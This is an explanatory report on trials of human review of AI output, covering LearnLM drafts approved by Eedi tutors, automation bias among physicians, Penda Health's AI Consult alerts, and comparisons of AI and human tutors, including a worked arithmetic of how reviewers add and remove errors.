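LearnLM's task was also easy in some ways, because Eedi supplied the correct answer and the likely misconception. The researchers warn that the results are weak evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where answers are open to interpretation. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and might be better at judging when to let a student leave.

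### No students had LearnLM alone

A human tutor could change every message in the LearnLM sessions, so the trial compares tutors who had AI drafts with tutors who didn't. A reader of Eedi's newsletter pointed out that students with LearnLM in effect had two tutors. The trial can't show how much the AI and the human tutor each contributed.

Removing the tutors could make the results worse or better. Without tutors to adjust the pace, more students might have given up, and the edits for clarity presumably spared some students confusion. But tutors changed about 410 drafts for pacing, often to end the questioning sooner. If the questioning was what helped students with the next topic, students who stuck with it might have learned more from LearnLM alone.

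### Learning from the drafts

Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM. One said, "I hadn't thought of explaining it that way before", and compared the experience to watching another teacher. Another had previously tried to identify a student's misconception herself, and noticed that LearnLM instead asked the student why they had chosen their answer.

These tutors may well be right, but tutors in the Tutor CoPilot trial reported improving even when they didn't have the tool. If Eedi's tutors did learn, they probably also used what they learned in their sessions without AI, since they switched between the two kinds of session on the same day. That would make LearnLM's measured advantage smaller than its true one.

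The chat logs could partly test the tutors' accounts because they contain messages that the same tutors wrote unaided throughout the seven weeks. A steady rise in questions asking students to explain themselves in these messages would support the accounts. But every tutor in the trial saw drafts at some point, so practice alone could also explain a rise.

Eedi surveyed the tutors before and after the trial and found a small group who were sceptical of the new role and worried about their future. By contrast, one tutor said she had come to feel disappointed whenever a session had no AI suggestions.

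### Several students at once

Of the 17 tutors, 14 said LearnLM's most useful feature was being able to support several students at once. The researchers couldn't measure this properly in the trial because tutors kept switching between the two kinds of session. Afterwards, they ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked as usual and six others played students. A new chat started every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

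Tutors working alone handled 2.3 chats at once on average, and tutors supervising LearnLM handled 3.5, or 52% more. But the supervised chats lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the number of chats per hour rose only 16%, from 35 to 41.

A tutor who handles 41 sessions an hour, with eight drafts a session, has to judge about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. In that time she has to remember which student is which, read the latest message, check the maths and decide whether the question suits this student. Approving a draft takes one click and rewriting it keeps her other students waiting, so a busy tutor has a good reason to approve an adequate draft, even without automation bias.

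If she handled six chats at once and each took as long as before, she would have just over six seconds per draft. The simulation measured how many chats tutors could keep going, not whether they still noticed mistakes. Its figure of 3.5 is close to the point where tutors could no longer cope, so it isn't a sensible target for a tutor who is supposed to check carefully.

### The 2026 trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began a larger trial in spring 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involves 1,525 students in ten British schools over 12 weeks, and compares four kinds of help:

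- videos and practice questions
- AI drafts based on the current question and the likely misconception
- AI drafts that also take account of the student's history
- a human tutor without AI

A tutor still reviews every AI message before the student sees it. Each student gets the same kind of help throughout, so benefits can build up over the term. The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardised test.

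Brazão (2026) planned for 1,200 students when registering the trial in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. The main comparison is between the two AI groups, which tests whether knowing the student's history helps. With 1,200 students, that comparison had only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, though it would almost certainly detect one of 0.2 SD. More students than planned took part. With that larger number and the same assumptions, the comparison between either AI group and human tutors would have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 SD. The trial could therefore show that supervised AI is much better or worse than a human tutor, but it could easily miss a small difference.

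Twelve weeks may also be too short to show an effect. Eedi's newsletter describes an earlier two-year trial of the whole platform with 3,448 students. It found no clear effect after six months, then 0.17 SD after a year, 0.46 after 18 months and about 0.3 after two years. If AI tutoring takes as long to affect a standardised test, a null result in the new trial would be weak evidence about its long-run value.

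Groot predicted that students given videos and practice questions would do worst and that the simpler AI tutor would roughly match the human tutors. Groot hoped that the AI with access to students' history would do best. Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and then for September, but none had appeared by early December. The results won't show how the AI performs alone, because the trial again has no group tutored by unsupervised AI.

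### Loosening review in stages

Having a tutor approve every message limits how cheap tutoring can get. The researchers estimated that LearnLM cut the cost of a session from about £1.00 to £0.86. The model's fee was less than half a penny of the £0.86, and almost all the rest was the tutor's time. A company that wants much cheaper tutoring has to have its tutors review less.

Groot says Eedi intends to move from a "human in the loop", who checks every message, to a "human on the loop", who steps in after an alert that a chat has gone off track. The AI's messages would then reach students without a human reading them first, so this counts as replacement with a human as backup.

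*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a year-long trial of Eedi's platform, which started in September 2026 in 28 British schools with about 15,000 students. The AI opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages, so the trial may already be close to letting the AI reply without approval. It compares year groups that use Eedi with year groups that don't, so it can't isolate the effect of dropping approval.

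Alerts would catch some of the problems that tutors fixed in 2025 much better than others. Frustrated students tend to ask to leave or type something rude, but a student who has accepted a false statement looks the same in the transcript as one who has understood.

A company can also loosen review gradually. It might start with tutors approving every message, then let messages go straight to students while tutors read every chat later that day, and eventually have tutors read only a random sample each week. The most important change is the move to reading chats afterwards, because mistakes then reach the student before a tutor can catch them, and catching them mainly helps later students.

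Checking a weekly sample of chats catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a platform has 10,000 chats a week and tutors read 200 of them. If the AI asks too many questions in one chat in 20, they will almost certainly notice. If one chat in 1,000 contains a serious error, ten students a week will see one, but the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of those chats. That might be acceptable in a lesson on fractions, but a crisis line would need to keep checking messages before sending them.

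The approval rate is a bad way to decide when to move to the next stage, because it rises both when the AI improves and when tutors stop reading carefully. A better check would be for someone who isn't under time pressure to reread a random sample of approved drafts. To be 95% confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is seriously wrong, that person would need to read about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors. Rereading all 2,691 drafts that tutors approved in the 2025 trial would come close to that standard if none had serious errors.

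A company could also test the change by first dropping approval in a random half of low-risk sessions. If students in both halves then did equally well on the next topic, and rereading the sessions turned up no more errors in the unapproved half, the tutors' approval was adding little. If students did worse without it, the company could weigh the difference against the 86 pence the tutor costs.

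## How well people and AI catch each other's errors

A reviewer stops some of an AI's mistakes and occasionally turns a good draft into a bad one. Whether review helps overall depends on how often each happens and how many mistakes the AI makes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a share e of the AI's drafts is wrong. Reviewers fix a share d of those, and spoil a share f of the good drafts, for example by "correcting" a right answer. The share of wrong replies that students or clients receive is then:

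e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. The table shows what happens to 10,000 drafts if reviewers catch 60% of errors (d = 60%) and spoil one good draft in 200 (f = 0.5%).

| | AI wrong in 2% of drafts | AI wrong in 0.5% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 50 |
| Errors reviewers fix | 120 | 30 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 80 | 20 |
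| Good drafts reviewers spoil | 49 | 50 |
| Wrong replies delivered | 129 (1.3%) | 70 (0.7%) |

The same reviewers cut the first AI's error rate by about a third and raise the second's by about 40%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the AI is wrong in about 0.8% of drafts. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to recheck whether review helps, even if its reviewers are just as good.

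In practice, d and f would probably change too. A tutor who finds a mistake every hour is likely to stay more alert than one who finds a mistake every month, so d may fall as models improve. But better drafts give tutors fewer reasons to edit, which would lower f. Edit rates such as LearnLM's can't show which effect is larger.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. With the better AI, reviewers remove 30 errors and add 50. If the 30 include wrong drug doses and the 50 are slightly confusing explanations, review is still worth having. With these numbers, it does more good than harm if the errors removed are, on average, more than about 1.7 times as serious as the ones added. A company could also lower f by telling reviewers to change a draft only when they see a serious problem.

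### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. It can lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis from the software, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. Researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice to measure how often people accept them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

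Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 20). Physicians given flawed advice also had the right top diagnosis less often, by 18 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect the other three, they lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

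The course didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI. A system that is wrong half the time is much worse than one a hospital would buy. If an AI were wrong in one case in 20, a 28-point loss in those cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 19 could easily make up for that.

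Time pressure may worsen the mistakes people make when they follow bad AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgement 38 times, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The 7% understates how often experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 assessments include many where the advice was good.

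### Do citations and explanations help?

Developers often show the AI's sources so that users can check its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how this affected 46 dermatology physicians. After answering each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, the physicians saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

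Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported CORA.

| Situation | What a good reviewer does | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switches to CORA's answer | 77% did (93 of 121) | 34% did (17 of 50) |
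| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keeps her own answer | 35% did (8 of 23) | 92% did (23 of 25) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA's answers were right far more often when its sources supported them. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The sources may not have caused all of this, because the researchers didn't vary them at random, and subtle errors are harder to notice and also easier to find plausible sources for.

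The paper's counts also let us estimate d and f if we treat the physicians as reviewers. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), more often than physicians were with its help. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, so d was about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, so f was about 10%. Human review therefore raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%. With the same d and f, review would have lowered the error rate only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

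Physicians kept their own wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, but gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17, so automation bias was not the main problem. Training that only made them more sceptical could therefore have made the results worse. They needed to get better at telling CORA's good answers from its bad ones.

The physicians were answering exam questions and gave their own answers before seeing CORA's, so a tutor approving drafts might behave differently. CORA also ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by late 2026 standards. A version running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would have left physicians with fewer errors to catch and more right answers that they could wrongly overrule.

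AI explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. These findings can be consistent. If an explanation makes people agree with the AI more, it raises average accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it can also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

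### When a pair beats the better of the two

Physicians with CORA did better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone. This pattern was already common before generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

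The average combined two opposite results. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better alone, the pair did 0.54 SD worse than the AI. One set of experiments they discuss used an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

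In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can often see that the AI has confused two species, but people who detect fake reviews barely better than chance have little basis for overruling the AI.

The type of task also mattered. When choosing between fixed options, pairs did 0.27 SD worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but when creating something, such as a text or an image, they did 0.19 SD better. That gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two results is statistically significant. Writing a reply to a student is closer to creating than to choosing, which is mildly encouraging for AI drafts that a tutor approves. The tutor can combine their own work with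 the AI's, for example by keeping its question and changing the tone, which a doctor usually can't do with two competing diagnoses.

The comparison with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to pairs. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the pair then has to beat that lucky score. A manager has to choose between them before seeing the results, so can't count on getting the higher score. This bias could explain part of a small shortfall, but it's unlikely to explain one as large as 0.54 SD.

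The problem persists with generative AI. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar shortfall in an almost entirely different set of studies. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, so this is worth testing further. The 2026 result is exploratory, however, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from others in ways that also help pairs.

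*AI Consilium* summarises trials with doctors that had similar results. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that giving physicians GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In 2025, they found that it improved physicians' decisions about how to care for patients, but the physicians took longer and didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI helped physicians both as a first opinion and as a second opinion, but physicians working with AI again did not prove better than the AI alone. Having physicians think before they see the AI's answer may have other benefits, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make the two together outperform the AI.

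### AI Consult, an AI that checks clinicians

When the human does the work and the AI looks for errors, a false alarm does harm only if the human acts on it or starts ignoring alarms. The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool built for Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a one-year internship and deals with everything from coughs to high blood pressure.

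Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri was examining an infant when she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sound that can be a sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch the problem and says she would have missed it on any other day. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect.

#### How the alerts work

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool developed. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs by itself. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o along with Kenyan treatment guidelines. An answer comes back in under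 three seconds on average, as one of three signals:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning the AI has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious problem, which she must acknowledge before continuing.

She can still ignore the advice in a red alert. If an alert flags an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, she can remove the drug or keep it.

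Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to limit red alerts, because clinicians who see too many start to ignore them. Early versions required more detail about patients' histories than clinicians could realistically record. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

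#### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results from March onwards, after clinicians had a first month to get used to the tool.

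| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. AI Consult helped but left most errors in place. Some errors never triggered an alert. When the tool's final signal on treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits. A clinician who took the green signal as proof that the treatment was right would make the second kind of automation bias mistake, overlooking a problem because no alert appeared.

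The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. If an alert reminded a clinician to write down a temperature she had already taken, her visit would get a better rating even though the patient received the same care. This could help explain why the largest improvement was in recorded history and examination. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, although random disagreement would be more likely to hide an effect than create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and helped with the analysis.

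When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got answers from fewer than four in ten patients.

#### Did clinicians trigger fewer alerts?

At the start, the AI's first response was red for at least one part of the record in about 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool. By the end, this had fallen to 35%. The software also checked the other clinicians' notes without showing them the results, and their rate stayed at 45% to 50%. The same AI rated both groups' notes, so a change in its strictness can't explain the gap.

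Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool trained clinicians to avoid common mistakes. That's reasonable, but the change may partly reflect clinicians learning what to write to avoid a pop-up. An early alert can also improve the rest of the visit, since a clinician who asks better questions is more likely to reach the right diagnosis. The researchers checked for this effect by looking only at alerts about the patient's history, and found the same decline.

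Some of the learning may also have come from human coaching about the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult fixed the problems behind red alerts only slightly more often than those who never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20% in the group with the tool, compared with 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

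### A trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

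Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If a clinic with many of the tool group's patients also had more failures for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

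The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Most coughs and fevers get better within two weeks even after a treatment error, so fewer errors may make little difference to the failure rate.

The notes improved again. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and treatment plan. But the tool did not clearly improve specific decisions, such as whether to give antibiotics to patients with a fever, or how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the AI cost to run.

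A panel of Kenyan family doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

The review formula helps explain why good advice had so little effect. When AI checks a human, d is the chance that the AI notices an error multiplied by the chance that the human fixes it. If clinicians fully follow one alert in five, even an AI that notices every error will get only about a fifth of them fully fixed. A better model can't raise that share much unless clinicians also respond to alerts more often. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study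 had found much larger effects once Penda started coaching clinicians.

The control group may also have been better than usual. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the new control group had probably seen AI Consult's alerts for months. If they had learned from the alerts, the trial would understate AI Consult's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

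### What a less accurate reviewer can add

Kenyan clinicians had the final say over an AI whose alerts were mostly sound. As AI gets better at diagnosis, more reviewers will be less accurate than the system they review. Microsoft AI announced an extreme case in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its MAI-DxO system makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests.

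The results, published in *Science*, came from simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the set-up, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary and asks for more information. A second language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The score depends on the final diagnosis and the cost of the tests.

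According to Park (2026) in the South Korean news site iNews24, MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Generalist doctors got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the AI got 80% and doctors 47%. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A specialist would probably be a more useful reviewer than a generalist.

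Suppose a doctor who is right 36% of the time reviews an AI that is right 83% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the AI will be right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the doctor in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A doctor who always knew which of them to trust could therefore raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. If she catches 60% of the AI errors she could catch, she adds less than 4 points, and she loses that gain if she overrules the AI in 7% of the cases where only it is right. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their own wrong answer in 36% of such cases.

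Even this is probably too optimistic, because doctors and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians working alone were right 73% of the time when CORA was right, but only 52% when it was wrong. For catching errors, a reviewer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong matters more than her overall accuracy.

She may do better on those cases if she has information the AI lacks. In the simulation, the second model supplies any finding in the record on request. In a clinic, someone has to hear the whoosh in the infant's chest, notice that a patient is hiding something, or know that he can't afford the test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish patient outcomes, and that Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model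 did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. There, too, hospital staff had already examined the patients and written down what they found.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI is therefore likely to add more by checking whether the notes match the patient, whether the plan is practical, and whether the AI has missed anything dangerous than by redoing the whole diagnosis. If she disagrees with the diagnosis, she could ask for a test or a specialist's opinion before overruling it. A maths tutor with a strong model could likewise leave the algebra to the model and step in when a student is confused or ready to stop, as Eedi's tutors often did when they edited LearnLM's drafts.

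## AI tutors that teach without a human tutor

When Eedi's tutors saw that a student was confused or ready to stop, they could change the AI's reply to suit. An AI tutor working alone has to detect these signs itself. Few experiments have randomly assigned students to either a human or an AI tutor. In the largest, StudentBench, the two were about equally good at preparing students for the GRE. In a smaller one in England, the human tutors did better.

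### StudentBench's direct comparison

In summer 2026, the careers platform Handshake invited about 70,000 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to join a paid study. Participants took a 27-question test in the style of the GRE's quantitative or verbal section and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated educational videos, before taking a second test without help. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, so the AI could not have seen them in training.

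The AI tutors were 13 general-purpose language models with only brief instructions on how to teach. Each model received the questions the student had got wrong, planned a lesson, taught by text chat and wrote practice problems. The human tutors also saw the student's mistakes, but taught over live video.

Northcutt and colleagues analysed results from 2,383 participants. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor (90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more). This difference passed the researchers' equivalence test, which used a generous margin of 4.09 points, and the result also holds with a margin of about 3.3 points.

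Human and AI tutors passed the equivalence test for the quantitative section but not for the verbal section, where human tutors had a higher average in all three topics. A student who wants help with reading can't assume that AI will do as well, although failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that humans teach verbal skills better.

In five of the seven topics, the best of the 13 AI tutors beat the human average. The top score tends to exaggerate a tutor's ability, because the best of 13 is usually also one of the luckiest. If all 13 were equally good, the top one would still score about 1.7 standard errors above their average. A different model led in each topic, which is consistent with luck playing a large part.

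#### How much the human comparison can bear

Northcutt and colleagues scored transcripts from 1,971 AI tutoring sessions but only 135 human ones, so their comparison of the two is less precise than the total of more than 2,000 suggests. Sessions with the same human tutor also aren't independent, because an excellent tutor raises all her students' scores. After allowing for this and for students who took part twice, the comparison had 1.59 degrees of freedom, about as much independent information as two or three measurements provide.

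The published interval is wider because of this, but it is a 90% interval, as is standard for equivalence tests. With so little independent information, a 95% interval would be much wider, running from about 3.1 points in the human tutors' favour to 2.0 in the AI's if calculated in the same way. At the end favouring human tutors, an AI tutor would provide only a little more than half the benefit of a human one. The correction for shared tutors is also an approximation that becomes unreliable with so few degrees of freedom. StudentBench is therefore strong evidence that AI tutoring beats no tutoring, but weaker evidence that it matches human tutors in general, because a slightly different group of human tutors could have changed the result.

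The participants were also close to ideal students for an AI tutor. They were adults who had volunteered for a paid study, and the researchers excluded sessions that students left unfinished, rushed through or spent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring how well AI teaches someone who is paying attention, but they remove the kind of student most likely to do badly with an AI tutor at school. They could also bias the comparison if more unmotivated students gave up on the AI than on a human tutor.

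It's unclear how much the teaching itself contributed to the gains, because students with an AI tutor did practice problems, the control group did none, and no group worked through GRE problems without a tutor. In the quantitative sessions, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students improved more. Some models with low scores for their lesson plans, practice problems or teaching style still produced gains equivalent to a human tutor's. If students improved mainly through practice, a good set of exercises might have produced much of the 6-point gain.

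#### Cost

The cheapest model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost less than 7 cents in usage fees per session. The researchers priced human tutors at $75 an hour, a rate that a test preparation company published in 2018, and calculated that Gemma cost 918 times less per point gained. This compares the AI's usage fees alone with a retail price for human tutoring, which has to cover a business's overheads as well as the tutor's pay.

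The calculation also includes points that students would have gained anyway. At $4.81 a point, a $75 session works out to a gain of about 15.6 points for students with human tutors, but they would probably have gained nearly nine of those without any tutoring. If those points are excluded, a human tutor costs about $11 a point. Gemma costs about 2 cents a point on the same rough basis, which is still several hundred times cheaper.

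Gemma only narrowly passed its own equivalence test, and the researchers did not correct for having tested about a dozen models. More expensive models weren't reliably better. Students learned more on average from Gemini 3.1 Pro than from GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost more, at $21.24 a session.

Handshake AI's researchers carried out the study, and the company funded it and used it to launch public rankings of AI tutors. The company benefits from attention to AI tutoring, but it has published the data and code so that others can check the results. The researchers measured only what students could do straight after the session, so nobody knows whether the students remembered the material a month later.

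### Hard maths problems at an English college

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, education researchers at the University of Cambridge, compared human and AI tutors in a study published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* in November 2026. Students aged 16 to 18 at a sixth-form college worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 东方财富网 (East Money, 2026), the researchers randomly assigned each student a teacher working one-to-one, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both the teacher and the AI gave hints but not answers.

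Students with the teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of how hard the problems were fell the most between the two rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of students in the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% in the teacher group and 32% in the search group. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on more hard problems, which depended mainly on how much students already liked a challenge.

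In Ennion's interpretation, the AI helped students keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. But students may have reported trying harder either because the AI kept them interested or because its hints left them with more of the work. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that AI may simply offer a different kind of support.

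The study had only about 50 students in each group, with 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires in total. The stress percentages fit 10 of 52 students with the AI and 3 of 52 with the teacher, a difference of seven students that could be due to chance. The results may also depend heavily on who did the teaching. In University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), Ennion says a grant paid for "a human teacher". If there was only one, the study compared an AI tutor with that particular teacher. Ennion had finished collecting data by August 2025, so the AI tutor was more than a year out of date when the results appeared.

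### How both results can hold

StudentBench measured what students could do after tutoring ended, while Ennion and McLellan counted the problems students solved with help available. A teacher who spots confusion quickly will get a student through more problems in 20 minutes, but some of that success comes from the teacher's help. In the 2025 LearnLM trial, most of the human tutors' lead over pre-written hints disappeared once students moved on to the next topic. The teacher's lead might have been much smaller if the sixth-form students had taken a test alone the next day.

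The two groups of students also needed different things from a tutor. StudentBench's AI tutors had a list of the questions each student had got wrong, so they could plan the hour around them. A sixth-former who gets stuck on an unfamiliar problem needs someone to work out what has just gone wrong, and perhaps to reassure them. A calm student who knows what to practise may therefore lose little by using an AI tutor instead of a person, while one who is stuck and upset stands to lose more.

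The age of the models probably matters too. StudentBench used models available in summer 2026, at least a year newer than those behind the Khan Academy tutor in Ennion and McLellan's study. Repeating the English experiment with a current model might well produce a smaller gap.

### AI tutors added to ordinary teaching

Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI tested an AI tutor alongside ordinary teaching in Sierra Leone. Among 1,763 students, it raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations, not far below the average effect of human tutoring.

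A trial at a large American public university had the opposite result. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which instructors' students would get a study assistant built on GPT-4o. It answered questions using course materials the instructor selected, and the instructor could set it either to explain directly or to act as a tutor.

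In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and did not improve homework scores. Students with access visited the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation in its discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students whose parents did not go to university.

If the assistant caused all this, it probably displaced more useful ways of learning. A student who can ask it a question at midnight has less reason to read the discussion board or email the instructor. Students who used it were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

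Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions its headline finding, with good reason. The researchers randomised instructors, so for many purposes the sample size is 30 rather than 2,379, and the 0.37 figure comes from only some of those instructors. Instructors also design their own courses and usually grade their own students. If a few instructors who got the assistant graded more strictly or set fewer online activities, grades and participation would be lower even if students learned just as much. With only 30 instructors, random assignment can easily leave large differences of this kind between the groups.

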